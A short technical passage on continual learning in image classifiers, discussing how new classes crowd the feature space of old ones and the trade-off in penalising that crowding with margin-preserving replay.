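ElAraby and colleagues call crowding an open challenge and suggest addressing it by regularising the features or using margin-preserving replay, though they did not test the latter. Ordinary replay only trains the network to keep classifying stored images of old classes correctly. A margin-preserving version would also have to penalise the network for letting new classes fill the space around the old ones.

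Such a penalty needs something to represent the unknown inputs, and BootOOD's mixed features are one candidate. But in continual learning, some inputs that are unknown now will belong to classes the network learns later. A network trained to keep the margin between cats and trucks empty may later have to learn dogs, whose features might naturally fall there. Too strong a penalty could therefore make new classes harder to learn, while too weak a penalty would let the crowding continue.
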